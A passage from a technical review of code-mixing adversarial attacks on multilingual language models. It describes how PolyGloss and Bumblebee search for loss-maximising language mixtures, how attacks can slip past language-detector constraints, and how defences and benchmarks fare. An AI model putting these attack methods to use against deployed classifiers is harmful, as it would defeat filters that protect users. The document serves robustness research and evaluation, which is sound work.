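mCLARE's French output is the review ending in "Ravel", the supposed change of language. It scored higher than all three English outputs, which contain only English words. The lowest score, 0.78, went to "In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold!"

The difference probably has little to do with the attacks. The French review has thirteen words and the English one has eight, and Lingua is less accurate on short pieces of English than on short pieces of French. "Opinion" is also a French word. The number of candidate languages also matters because the confidences must sum to one across all the languages loaded. A detector with 75 languages divides that total among more candidates than one with five, and the researchers don't report how many they loaded.

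They required a confidence of at least 0.5 for an output to count as valid, and all nine pass. No threshold would separate the "Ravel" review from the rest. A threshold just above 0.97 would reject it and seven others, including good English text, and would keep only the generator's French sentence.

When the detector's confidences sum to one, a language that scores above 0.5 must be its top choice, so a threshold of 0.5 is slightly stricter than requiring the same top label. This threshold can catch a full translation or a mostly foreign text, but it isn't designed to catch a single foreign word.

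Measuring the fall in confidence, as the training objective does, would be fairer to the English sentences. If "I love that it keeps the wine cold" had scored 0.80, an output at 0.78 would have lost only 0.02. The paper doesn't report the scores of the original sentences, so readers can't make this comparison. Even with those scores, the comparison wouldn't help much with "Ravel", because confidence in the altered review can have fallen by at most 0.03.

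### Texts in two languages

Enforcing a constraint on mixed text requires identifying which languages a sentence contains. Burchell and colleagues tested whether fast, general-purpose detectors could do this. They adapted OpenLID, a fastText detector for about 200 languages, to return every language with a confidence above 0.3. They also built MultiLID, which replaces softmax with a separate score for each language, so that two languages can both score highly. They counted an answer as correct only if it named exactly the languages present.

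OpenLID was right on 92.6% of professionally translated sentences in a single language, but on only 0.6% to 3.7% of mixed sentences, depending on which of six language pairs they came from. MultiLID, which doesn't use softmax, did somewhat better on mixed sentences, at 1.8% to 15.3%, but made more false identifications, so removing softmax is not enough to solve the problem. The researchers partly blame the reliance on n-grams, which they think represent short switches poorly.

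In the Turkish–English collection, where nearly every sentence was mixed, OpenLID detected Turkish in 95% of the sentences that contained it and English in only 3%. An attack could probably add English phrases to a Turkish post without changing OpenLID's label for it. OpenLID also returned no language for 12% of the mixed Spanish–English sentences, so anyone who uses it to enforce a constraint has to decide whether an empty answer passes.

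More recent detectors still rarely identify both languages in a mixed text. Ojo and colleagues took the two most likely languages from each detector and checked whether both were right. The best result for any language pair was 16%, for OpenLID on Basque and Spanish, and most results were close to zero. The detectors often found one of the two languages, so a mixed input can pass a constraint that only checks whether the original language still ranks first.

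### Checking word by word

A word-level detector labels each word separately, so eleven French words can't hide one English word. With a detector of this kind, a stricter version of the constraint would be:

C_word(x, x_adv) is true if and only if every language found among the words of x_adv is also found among the words of x.

If the detector were perfect, this rule would reject the Spanish "ayuda" in a German review and the French "ambitieux et" in an English one. It would also work for originals that already mix languages. For example, it would allow changing "The khana was very good" to "The khana was very achha", because the original already contains Hindi.

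Ordinary language detectors are trained on sentences and are bad at identifying the language of single words, which makes it hard to enforce the rule by checking each word. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences and only 0.31 for single words. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian Nynorsk, which was also its top label for "same" and "lady" on their own.

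MaskLID, the method for mixed text introduced earlier, depends on these unreliable word scores. It predicts one language for the whole text, removes every word for which that language is among the most likely candidates, and runs the detector again on what is left. It stops when the remainder is shorter than a set minimum. For "The khana was very good", the remainder should be "khana", which is five letters long. With a minimum of ten letters, MaskLID would stop and report only English. With a minimum of five, it would have to identify the language of a single word.

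Radoła and colleagues made two changes. They trained a new detector, LiteLID, on single words as well as sentences, which raised the average probability for the correct language of a word to 0.50. They also replaced MaskLID's step-by-step removal with a method that assigns all the words at once. It looks for the assignment with the highest total score, subject to limits on the number of languages, and in some versions it subtracts a penalty for each language used. They tested the systems on eight language pairs, again counting an answer as correct only if it named exactly the right languages:

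| System | Correct on mixed sentences | Correct on single-language sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, top choice only | 0% | 97% |
| MaskLID with GlotLID | 30% | 76% |
| MaskLID with LiteLID | 39% | 94% |
| New method, tuned for single-language text | 42% | 96% |
| New method, balanced | 54% | 88% |
| New method, tuned for mixed text | 67% | 4% |

The zero in the first row is unavoidable because a detector that outputs one label can't report two languages. The version in the last row finds more mixtures, but it reports two languages for almost everything. The version tuned for single-language text is probably the most useful for a language-consistency constraint, because it would rarely reject an attack that stayed in one language. But it would still miss many mixtures.

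Romanised text, such as Hindi in Latin letters, is even harder to identify. OpenLID's training data contains no romanised Indian languages, so Burchell and colleagues had to leave Hindi and Nepali out of their tests. Lingua discards languages that don't use the text's alphabet, so it would presumably never label "Khana bahut achha tha" as Hindi. Radoła and colleagues tested romanised Hindi and Nepali mixed with English. Their method's word-level F1 was 0.80 for Hindi–English and 0.77 for Nepali–English, compared with 0.88 to 0.96 for the four other pairs with word labels. They expect less regular romanisation, such as Arabic in Latin letters, to be harder.

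Word-level rules also produce more false alarms, because the detector can make an error on every word. If a detector wrongly marks 5% of words as foreign and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one word in 49% of thirteen-word sentences that have no foreign words. A 5% error rate is realistic, since *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (2016) reports accuracies in the mid-90s for systems built for word-level detection in mixed text. An attack can reduce the problem by checking only the words it has changed, but it then needs a detector that works on one or two words at a time.

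Some words have no single correct language label. "Prologue" is both English and French. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* describes annotators who disagreed over whether "leggings" in a Turkish–German conversation was English or had already become German, and reports a labelling project in which almost 7% of the distinct words received more than one language label. Names are also hard to label. If the rule treats them as belonging to no language, "Ravel" passes, and an attack can insert any number of surnames. If it treats them as foreign, a French review that mentions a German brand fails. Burchell and colleagues recommend deciding such cases according to what the labels are for. A constraint meant to keep a review readable for French speakers could reasonably accept "Ravel" as a name and leave another constraint to reject it for making no sense.

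Detection speed also limits how many candidates an attack can check. On a desktop computer, the balanced version of the new method took about 25 seconds for 80 sentences. At that rate, an attack that tested 4,096 candidates for one input would need more than twenty minutes for language checks alone.

### When the attack optimises against the detector

The accuracies above come from texts that nobody wrote to fool a detector. An attack that uses a detector as a constraint searches for texts that pass it, so it may find texts that the detector misclassifies. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) uses the term "second-order" for invalid texts that pass a constraint because the model checking it is wrong. Researchers may mistake this flaw in the checking model for a flaw in the victim model.

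Morris attacked two models that measure similarity of meaning. Second-order examples existed for both but were typically less common than ordinary adversarial examples. The Universal Sentence Encoder worked well as a constraint, and BERTScore was almost useless. These results show that checkers can differ a lot in how easily an attack defeats them, but they don't give a failure rate for language detectors.

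Because fastText averages over words, an attack can easily offset a foreign word with a strongly English one. In the two-language example above, four English words and one Hindi word had an average difference of 2.4 and a confidence of 0.92. If the attack replaces one of the English words with another that scores 12 points in favour of English, the average rises to 4 and the confidence to 0.98, the same as for a fully English text, even though the Hindi word is still there. An attack that follows the detector's gradient can find this substitution without anyone designing it, because adding strongly English words reduces the penalty just as removing foreign ones does.

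Similar errors occur without an attacker. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) used an n-gram detector to collect web text in hundreds of languages. Half of the text it labelled as Oromo, a language of East Africa, was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times. The letter sequences in "essay" are among the most common in Oromo. They also found that repeating a letter sequence could raise the detector's confidence in a wrong language, which they compared to adversarial examples. Someone attacking an Oromo classifier could use English text that repeats "essay", and a detector like theirs might accept it as Oromo.

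For many less common languages, people judged only about 5% of the collected text to be in the right language, even though the detectors had done well on held-out tests. The figure is so low partly because these languages are rare on the web, so even a tiny share of mislabelled English pages outnumbers the genuine ones. An attack starts from a text whose language is known, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a language constraint fails. But small error rates also matter in a large search. If a detector wrongly accepts 1% of out-of-language texts and an attack tries 32 of them for one input, the chance that at least one gets through is about 28%, assuming the errors are independent.

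Scoring the finished texts with a second detector, as Roth and colleagues probably did, makes this less likely if the two detectors differ in training data and method. Their three selected samples can't settle whether the generator had learned to exploit Lingua, but they show no clear sign of it. The generator's English output scored lower than those of both baselines, and its French and German outputs scored higher.

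Using two detectors gives less protection when both make the same mistakes. FastText, CLD3 and Lingua all use short sequences of letters, and all three lose accuracy on short texts. If two of them agree that a long review is French, that is weak evidence about the language of its last word. A different kind of check would add more protection. For example, Caswell and colleagues filtered their web text with lists of common words in about 500 languages, and also tried transformer detectors. With these methods, the typical share of text in the right language rose from 5.5% to 71.2%.

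Researchers also have to keep the second detector out of the search. If they generate new candidates until one passes Lingua, or adjust the attack's settings until Lingua's scores improve, they are optimising against Lingua too. They would need a third detector, or people who can read the language, to check whether the text is still in that language.

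## What do attacks that mix languages on purpose show?

The attacks and checks described so far treat a foreign word as a fault, but the two attacks in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021) insert foreign words and phrases deliberately. They are designed to preserve a text's meaning but not its language. The usual multilingual test sets keep each text in one language, so a model can do well on English, Hindi and Swahili separately without anyone having checked how it handles a sentence that combines them.

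Tan and Joty tested the attacks mainly on XNLI, a set of 5,010 sentence pairs with translations into fifteen languages. The task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The three labels are equally common, so guessing gets about 33% right. They attacked two sizes of XLM-R, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and a similar model called Unicoder. All four had been trained on text in about a hundred languages and then on English examples of the task. The attacks always started from the English version, so English was the matrix language.

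### Words from a dictionary

The simpler attack, PolyGloss, looks up each English word in bilingual dictionaries. A dictionary may list several translations with different meanings. For "bank", a French dictionary would give both "banque", where people keep money, and "rive", the side of a river. PolyGloss therefore filters the candidates, keeping only those that also appear in a reference translation of the whole sentence. If the French translation contains "banque" and not "rive", only "banque" is kept. This works because a single sentence rarely uses the same word in two senses.

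PolyGloss then goes through the text word by word. At each word it tries the remaining candidates, measures the victim model's loss for each and keeps the version with the highest loss. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the model's confidence in the correct label, so it rises as that confidence falls. The attack doesn't need the model's parameters, and Tan and Joty call it black-box. But it needs the model's confidence, which someone trying to get past a platform's filter usually can't see.

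These are the accuracies, in percent, on the thirteen XNLI languages for which suitable dictionaries existed:

| Victim model | Unchanged text | PolyGloss with filter | PolyGloss without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 81.10 | 28.28 | 6.06 |
| XLM-R base | 75.42 | 12.27 | 2.17 |
| mBERT | 67.54 | 9.24 | 2.15 |
| Unicoder | 74.98 | 11.33 | 1.99 |

The gap between the last two columns could mean that the unfiltered attack succeeds by using wrong translations. Tan and Joty suspected instead that the filter gives the search little to choose from, because it leaves only about one candidate per language. When they added eighteen languages and kept the filter on, XLM-R large fell to 8.76%, close to the unfiltered result. So the number of candidates clearly matters a lot. The test doesn't rule out that wrong translations also contributed, though, and the filter is less reliable for the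 added languages because their translations were machine-generated.

### Phrases from aligned translations

The second attack, Bumblebee, needs no dictionary. It takes phrases directly from translations of the sentence. One of the paper's examples has the premise "We didn't know where they were going" and the hypothesis "We didn't know where the people were traveling to". The correct label is entailment. Bumblebee handles the hypothesis in four steps:

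1. It gets a translation into each embedded language. XNLI already contains these, and machine translation can supply others.
2. It aligns each translation with the English, using a model that links words with similar vectors. In French, "people" should link to "gens" and "traveling" to "allaient".
3. It turns the links into pairs of matching phrases, such as "the people" with "les gens".
4. It moves through the sentence and tries the available phrases at each position, keeping the version with the highest loss. A grammatical rule called the equivalence constraint blocks some swaps that would disrupt the word order.

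The search might go as follows. The first and last versions are from the paper, while the other two and all the numbers are invented:

| Hypothesis | Confidence in "entailment" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| We didn't know where the people were traveling to. | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| We didn't know where die Leute were traveling to. | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| We didn't know where les gens were traveling to. | 0.70 | 0.36 |
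| We didn't know where les gens allaient. | 0.30 | 1.20 |

At "the people", the French phrase raises the loss more than the German one, so Bumblebee keeps the French and moves on. Replacing the verb as well lowers the model's confidence enough that it predicts another label. In the real case, XLM-R wrongly switched to "neutral". The French means "the people were going", which is, if anything, closer to the premise than the original wording.

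The switched label is sometimes correct. In another example, the premise mentions a girl across town who can help, and the hypothesis, "There is no one who can help me", contradicts it. Bumblebee replaced the first three words with an Arabic word that means "there is". Unless the typesetting lost a negation, the new hypothesis means there is someone who can help, and XLM-R's new answer, "entailment", is correct. Tan and Joty acknowledge that they can't guarantee preserved meaning because the aligner makes mistakes, such as often linking the English "the" to a Chinese possessive particle. A search for the highest loss will tend to select the mistakes that change the label.

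### The mixture or the search?

Tan and Joty also measured what happens when nobody searches. They took the same candidate phrases and chose among them at random, averaging over five runs. On all fifteen XNLI languages, the accuracies were:

| Victim model | Unchanged text | Random mixing | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |
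| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 |

Mixing alone lowered XLM-R large's accuracy by about 5 points, and searching for the worst mixture lowered it by another 67. The 89.75% success rate in the paper's abstract therefore mostly reflects the search and is not the rate at which XLM-R fails on mixed text.

The 5-point drop probably understates the harm from random mixing, because the "unchanged" figure averages the model's accuracy over fifteen languages, while the mixtures all start from English, which these models handle better than most. XLM-R base averages 74.06% over the fifteen languages but 81.32% in the paper's experiment with only English and French. Compared with accuracy on English alone, random mixing would look more harmful, though still far less harmful than the search.

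A model can be right on three quarters of random mixtures and still fail on over 90% of sentences under attack, because the attack needs only one bad mixture per sentence. If each mixture had a 25% chance of causing an error, independently of the others, ten attempts would find at least one error 94% of the time. Mixtures of the same sentence share most of their words, so the errors aren't independent and the real rise is slower. But the attack has many mixtures to choose from. With five replaceable phrases and fourteen embedded languages, a sentence has 15⁵ versions, or about 760,000. Bumblebee's step-by-step search would test at most 70 of them, since it fixes each phrase before moving to the next. Because one error per sentence is enough, accuracy can also fall far below the 33% expected from guessing.

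The number of languages matters for the same reason. Tan and Joty ran Bumblebee on XLM-R base with different sets of languages embedded in English:

| Embedded languages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Romanian | 56.26 |
| French | 49.00 |
| Swahili | 38.54 |
| Vietnamese | 36.32 |
| German and French | 35.84 |
| Hindi and Urdu | 29.12 |
| Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese | 12.53 |
| All fourteen | 3.53 |

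XLM-R base kept 38.54% accuracy when the attack could use only Swahili, eleven times its accuracy when the attack could use every XNLI language. Adding French and then Spanish to Swahili raised the attack's success rate from 49% to 69% and then to 76%. A more thorough search, which kept three partial versions at each step instead of one, raised the success rate by only about one point.

The choice of permitted languages is therefore itself a strong constraint. If any language is allowed, the attack's success rate is weak evidence about people who speak two. Salesforce AI Research makes a similar point in its blog post, noting that the 8.18% figure comes from letting the attack choose among up to fifteen languages and that mixing two does less damage. Even the two-language figures describe the worst mixture the search could find. Tan and Joty report random mixing only for the full set of languages,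 so readers can't tell from their results how XLM-R would do on an average mixture of English and Swahili.

The task may exaggerate the effect too. Models often rely on word overlap between the two sentences to predict entailment, and replacing a phrase in one sentence reduces that overlap. Tan and Joty tested this by pairing a premise in one language with a hypothesis in another, without mixing languages inside either sentence. XLM-R base's accuracy fell from 74.06% to 66.09%, about as much as under random mixing. A spam filter classifies one text at a time, so it has no such overlap to lose. Question answering also involves comparing texts, though, and Bumblebee lowered XLM-R large's F1 score on one such task from 75.64 to 35.32 by changing only the question.

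### Training on mixed text

Adversarial training, the usual defence, adds attacked examples to the training data. Running Bumblebee on all 392,702 English training examples would be slow, so Tan and Joty used a faster method. They counted how often each language appeared in Bumblebee's successful attacks and sampled two languages for each training example according to those frequencies. They then translated the example into both languages, aligned the translations and gave each phrase a 0.5 probability of being replaced. This method does not search for mixtures that produce a high loss. They made nine mixed versions of each example and trained the model on the enlarged set once instead of on the original set ten times, which kept the number of training steps the same.

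They compared the result for XLM-R base with ordinary training and with training on complete translations into the same sampled languages:

| Test | Ordinary training | Full translations | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text, fifteen languages | 74.06 | 77.25 | 77.10 |
| Premise and hypothesis in different languages | 66.09 | 72.01 | 75.46 |
| Old attacks, made against the original model | 3.53 | 29.44 | 50.21 |
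| New attack, Swahili | 38.54 | 50.53 | 58.58 |
| New attack, Filipino (not in the task training) | 36.96 | 44.37 | 49.14 |
| New attack, all XNLI languages | 3.53 | 7.04 | 12.63 |

The retrained model gets half of Bumblebee's old examples right (third row), but its accuracy drops to 12.63% when Bumblebee attacks it directly (last row). The old examples were the worst mixtures for a different model, and the new search finds others that fool the retrained one. Reporting only the third row would considerably overstate how well the defence works.

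Still, the training helped with every set of languages tested, including one missing from the task training, and did not reduce performance on unchanged text. Translated training data alone accounts for a good part of the gain. The added benefit of mixing is clearest when the premise and hypothesis are in different languages, which suggests that the model came to rely less on matching words. The experiment covered one model and one task.

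### Dialogue systems

Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, applied the idea to assistants that handle flight enquiries. Such a system has to identify what the user wants (the intent) and pick out details such as the departure city and the date (the slots). They used MultiAtis++, which has 893 test sentences in each of seven languages, and attacked versions of XLM-R and mBERT, some trained on the task in all seven languages and others only in English.

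Their attack embeds one language at a time, because most people who mix languages are bilingual. It visits the words in random order and replaces one with its translation whenever that doesn't lower the loss. One variant translates each word in isolation, which turned "what are the flights from las vegas to ontario" into "what sind die flights from las vegas to ontario". The other takes the replacement from an aligned translation of the sentence. For the models trained in all seven languages, the results were:

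| Measure | Before attack | Word translated alone | Word from aligned sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intents correct | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Slots (F1) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Everything in the sentence correct | 83% | 14% | 35% |

The models trained only in English did worse, with 5% and 10% of sentences entirely correct after the two attacks, down from 60%.

The last row of the table looks much worse than the other two because one wrong slot makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If a sentence has four slots and the model gets each right independently, it gets all four right 81% of the time at 95% per slot, but only 13% of the time at 60%. The drop from 83% to 14% is therefore roughly what one would expect from the fall in slot quality. The models still usually identified what the user wanted.

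Some of the damage also comes from bad translations. In a published example of the alignment variant, "please find flights available" became "encontre find flights disponíveis". "Encontre" is Portuguese for "find", so the attack replaced "please" with a second "find". The variant that ignores context did more damage, probably in part because it chose wrong word senses. Birshert and Artemova tested no random mixtures, so their results can't separate the damage caused by mixing languages from the damage caused by the search.

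The defence continued the models' general language training on 29,304 randomly mixed sentences before teaching them the task. The share of entirely correct sentences roughly doubled for the English-only models and rose by about 15% in relative terms for the others (for example, from 14% to about 16%). These numbers don't support the abstract's claim that the defended models' performance is comparable to performance on unmixed text.

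*AdvCodeMix* (2021) instead attacks text that already mixes languages. It alters the most influential words in Bengali–English and Hindi–English texts, and it lowered the F1 scores of classifiers for both pairs. A constraint that required a single language would reject these original texts before the attack had changed anything.

### Current language models

The 2021 results concern encoders with at most 550 million parameters. Large language models are now used for many of the same tasks, and several groups have since tested them on mixed-language text.

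In January 2026, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues published *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite hard factual questions by mixing English with twelve other languages, four of them in two scripts. It wrote four versions of each question: one with random switches, one meant to sound natural, and two that followed the grammar of English or of the other language. Eleven models then answered the originals and the rewrites. Scores fell by about 11% on average in relative terms. These are some of them:

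| Model | English question | Mixed question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.10 | 36.83 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.30 | 22.23 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.30 | 16.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.50 | 17.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.40 | 8.38 |

The method of mixing languages made little difference to scores. Averaged over the models, they ranged from 14.42 to 14.94 across the four methods, compared with 16.89 for the English questions. Qwen3 4B's score was stable, but the model answered only 8% of the English questions correctly, so its score had little room to fall and its stability isn't evidence of robustness.

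The 11% drop isn't comparable with Bumblebee's much larger ones, because GPT-5.2 wrote the questions without querying the models that would answer them. The right comparison is with random mixing in 2021, where XLM-R large lost 6% of its accuracy and XLM-R base lost 12%. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but these numbers give no reason to think that mixing has become harmless. Winata and colleagues also compared the mixed questions only with English ones. Many of the rewrites are largely in the other language, so part of the drop may reflect how well a model knows Marathi or Toba Batak rather than mixing.

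In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these effects better by mixing in both directions. They tested eight models on reading comprehension, general knowledge and XNLI. Putting foreign nouns into English text lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.66–0.67, but putting English nouns into text in other languages often helped. For example, Mistral 7B's accuracy on Arabic text rose from 0.35 to 0.48, presumably because the model handles English better than Arabic. A model's command of the two languages seems to matter more than whether they are mixed.

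Mohamed and colleagues expected replacing about 20% of the words at random to do more harm than replacing nouns grammatically, but the two did similar damage. Mixing in four languages was also not reliably worse than mixing in two. Llama 70B scored 0.70 on the general-knowledge test with French and German nouns, and 0.70 again when Arabic and Chinese were added. In Tan and Joty's experiments, by contrast, extra languages did severe damage. This is probably because extra languages help an attack mainly by giving its search more options, and Mohamed and colleagues ran no search.

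Some newer models perform almost as well on mixed-language text as on text in one language. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, mixed Romanian news sentences with English, German, French or Italian and asked models to tell satire from factual reporting. Without task-specific training, the F1 score of Gemma 3 27B fell from 49.9 to 37.0. The drops were much smaller for its successor Gemma 4 31B (70.2 to 68.1), GPT-5 mini (71.3 to 69.5) and GPT-6 Luna (68.1 to 67.0).

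The mixing method did matter here. Translating a random half of the words lowered the models' scores by 9 points on average, while translating grammatically complete phrases usually lowered them by less than 3. *Lost in the Mix* replaced only 20% of the words, which may explain the different finding. Weaker models' errors also tended toward one label. Gemma 3 wrongly labeled 76% of factual sentences as satire before mixing and 98% after random replacement. An attacker could therefore get the satire label from such a model without any search, but random replacement wouldn't help produce the opposite label.

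These three studies show that current models handle average mixtures fairly well, though some models do much better than others. None of the studies searched for the worst mixture, so they don't show how much a Bumblebee-style search would lower the same models' performance.

### Do these attacks give a lower bound?

Tan and Joty suggest that accuracy under attack could serve as a lower bound on accuracy with real code-mixed text. Birshert and Artemova say the same about their attack. The Salesforce post makes the stronger claim that the lower bound can be estimated accurately. If accuracy under attack does provide a lower bound, researchers could test language pairs for which nobody has collected real code-mixed data.

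The reasoning behind it is simple. For each sentence i, let X_i be the set of mixtures that the attack can build, and let r_i be what a bilingual person would have written. Count 1 if the model handles a mixture correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then, whenever r_i is in X_i,

(lowest count in X_i) ≤ (count for r_i)

Averaging over all sentences gives the bound. The argument requires that r_i is in X_i and that the attack finds the lowest count.

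The first condition often fails. Both attacks only replace words and phrases with translations. Tan and Joty's samples of real mixing include "enojide", the Spanish word for "angry" with an ending altered by the speaker, which no dictionary or translation would supply. When Tan and Joty wrote the Hindi in Latin letters, as people often do online, XLM-R's accuracy fell further. If real text contains difficulties that the attack can't produce, a model may do worse on it than its accuracy under attack suggests.

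The second condition also fails, because Bumblebee tests only a tiny fraction of the possible mixtures. The true worst-case score may therefore be lower than the one it finds. This matters little when the score is 8%, which can't fall much further, but if a model scored 80% under attack, a better search might find many more failures.

The attacks' translation errors have the opposite effect. When an error changes which label is correct, the scoring counts a correct answer as a mistake, which lowers the result. The bound still holds, but it is less informative.

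Even a valid bound may be too loose to use. A developer learns almost nothing from knowing that XLM-R large will get at least 8% of real mixed sentences right, given that it got 75% of random mixtures right. A high bound would be useful as reassurance. The bound also doesn't reliably rank models. XLM-R base scores 6 points higher than mBERT on random mixtures but about 1 point lower under Bumblebee. A developer choosing between them for bilingual users who aren't trying to fool the model should probably give more weight to the random result.

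Neither 2021 paper measured accuracy on real mixed text, so the claim remains untested. Tan and Joty support it by analogy to earlier work, in which a system that withstood altered word endings also coped better with dialect. Birshert and Artemova say that no real code-switched dialogue data existed to test whether their defence would help real users. Filtering synthetic mixtures for realism could bring them closer to real text, but *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of code-mixing research, finds that existing quality metrics are unreliable on mixed text.

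Smădu and colleagues came closest to checking this. They had people vet some of their synthetic sentences and kept 391, derived from 50 originals. The stronger models did worse on these than on the full synthetic set. GPT-6 Luna scored 58.1, compared with 67.0 on the full set, and GPT-5 mini scored 59.6, compared with 69.5. Smădu and colleagues think that the models react to patterns in the synthetic text. The 50 originals may also be harder than average, which can't be ruled out because the published results don't include scores on them before mixing. Either way, a model that scores well on average synthetic mixtures may not score as well on mixtures that people accept.

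## Which mixtures would a bilingual actually write?

Anyone who accepts mixed-language text as a valid perturbation still has to reject jumbled text. An English–Hindi bilingual might well write "The khana was very good", but probably not "Khana the was bahut good". Linguists have long studied where speakers switch languages, and two of their proposals are precise enough for a program to apply.

### Switching where the grammars line up

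Poplack (1980), in *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*, analysed 1,835 switches between Spanish and English by 20 Puerto Rican residents of New York. One of the two rules she proposed, the free morpheme constraint, excludes switches inside a word, such as "eat-iendo", an English verb with a Spanish ending. Sankoff and Poplack accept "flipeando", though, because speakers pronounce the whole word as Spanish. This rule is therefore hard to apply to written text, which doesn't show pronunciation.

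The second rule, the equivalence constraint, is that speakers tend to switch only where the order of the elements on both sides of the switch is grammatical in both languages. For example, English has "told him" where Spanish has "le dije", with the pronoun first, so the rule predicts no switch between "told" and "him". One of Poplack's speakers said "I told him that pa' que la trajera ligero" ("so that he would bring it fast"), switching at a clause boundary where both languages use the same order.

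Fewer than 1% of the switches broke this rule. Most of the exceptions, such as "I got a lotta blanquito friends", involved adjectives, which usually follow the noun in Spanish. The low figure is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because about half of the switches were whole sentences, tags such as "you know" and other segments that can hardly break a rule about word order. English and Spanish also have similar word order, so even random switching would often obey the rule.

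Poplack also found that less fluent bilinguals rarely produced ungrammatical mixtures. They mostly switched between sentences or added tags, while fluent bilinguals switched within sentences more often. The plausibility of a mixture can therefore depend on how fluent the writer is.

### Inserting phrases into one grammar

The other proposal is the matrix-language model, which the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton set out in 1993. *Grammatical Constraints on Intra-sentential Code-Switching* (Bhat, Choudhury and Bali, 2016) turned both proposals into programs. Their version of the matrix-language model lets phrases from the embedded language fill places in the matrix language's sentence structure. Function words, such as prepositions, determiners and auxiliary verbs, can't change language on their own. Once an embedded phrase begins, the sentence can't return to the matrix language until that phrase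 ends.

The two proposals give different answers for Hindi and English, because an English preposition comes before its noun phrase and the Hindi equivalent comes after it. "Saturday is boring from that perspective" is "Shanivar neeras hai uss nazariye se" in Hindi, or word for word "Saturday boring is that perspective from". Bhat and colleagues compare three mixtures:

| Mixture | Equivalence constraint | Matrix-language model |
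|---|---|---|
| Shanivar neeras hai from that perspective | permitted | permitted |
| Shanivar neeras hai that perspective se | barred | permitted |
| Shanivar neeras hai that nazariye se | permitted | barred |

In "that perspective se", the English noun phrase comes before the Hindi word for "from", an order that English doesn't allow. The matrix-language model permits it because the order comes from Hindi and "that perspective" is a complete phrase. In "that nazariye se", only the determiner is English. This satisfies the equivalence constraint, since both languages put "that" before its noun, but the matrix-language model rules out switching a determiner alone.

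Either rule would greatly restrict an attack. For the nine-word sentence "Our chance of survival in this war is low", the equivalence program generated 14 mixtures and the matrix-language program 34. If each word could be kept or translated independently, there would be 512 versions in the English word order alone.

### Counterexamples and a reply

Bhat and colleagues found that both programs rejected patterns that are common in Hindi–English posts on social media. The equivalence program rejected "Our sambhavna of survival in this war is low", in which a Hindi noun replaces "chance", because the noun isn't where Hindi grammar would put it. An attack that followed this rule couldn't make one of the simplest substitutions. The researchers therefore relaxed the rule to let nouns, adjectives and other content words switch freely.

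Poplack (2013), in *The second decade (1973–1983)*, replies that most of the proposed counterexamples are single words. She treats nearly all of these as borrowings, which take on the grammar of the surrounding language, so a rule about switches doesn't apply to them. She adds that bilingual speakers actually produced relatively few of the counterexamples. In her view, insertion-based models account for single-word mixing, which makes up most language mixing, but not for the rarer multiword switches.

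If Poplack is right, the equivalence constraint still holds but applies to far fewer of the changes attacks make. It wouldn't apply to most substitutions in PolyGloss, which replaces one word at a time. A check on those would have to test whether the new word behaves like a word of the host language, as "khana" does after "the".

Grammatical rules also don't account for word choice. Bhat and colleagues asked five bilinguals to rate, from 0 to 5, how likely they were to hear or use certain mixtures. "Shanivar neeras hai from that point of view", nearly the same as the mixture that both programs permit, averaged 2.4, with individual scores from 1 to 4. "Saturday is boring uss nazariye se" averaged 3.6. Some judges said that words like "neeras" ("boring") are too formal for mixed speech. Five people in their early twenties are too small and narrow a group to show what Hindi–English bilinguals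 accept in general, but their disagreement suggests that a single yes-or-no rule won't fit everyone.

### What a count of foreign words misses

A much simpler approach is to measure how mixed a sentence is. Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, introduced the code-mixing index (CMI), and Gambäck and Das (2016) extended the idea to whole collections of text. For one sentence, the index is

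CMI = 100 × (1 − w_max / n)

where n is the number of words with a language label and w_max is the number of words in the sentence's most frequent language. A sentence in one language scores 0, and an even split between two languages scores 50.

Three of the sentences below come from Kodali, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, along with the verdicts on them. The shuffled one is invented. All of them are attempts at "I conduct research on code-mixing":

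| Sentence | Hindi words | English words | CMI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main code-mixing par research karta hoon | 4 | 2 | 33.3 | acceptable |
| Par karta research main hoon code-mixing (shuffled) | 4 | 2 | 33.3 | word salad |
| I do shodhkarya on code-mixing | 1 | 4 | 20.0 | grammatical but unnatural |
| Main conduct research code-mixing par | 2 | 3 | 40.0 | unacceptable |

The first two sentences both score 100 × (1 − 4/6) = 33.3 because the index doesn't depend on word order. An upper limit on the index wouldn't help either, because any limit that allows the acceptable sentence also allows "I do shodhkarya on code-mixing", which scores only 20. "The khana was very good" also scores 20, even though "khana" is an everyday word and "shodhkarya" is formal.

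Counting switch points, places where the language changes between adjacent words, gives an even worse result here. The acceptable sentence has four, while "I do shodhkarya on code-mixing" and "Main conduct research code-mixing par" have two each.

### Asking bilinguals

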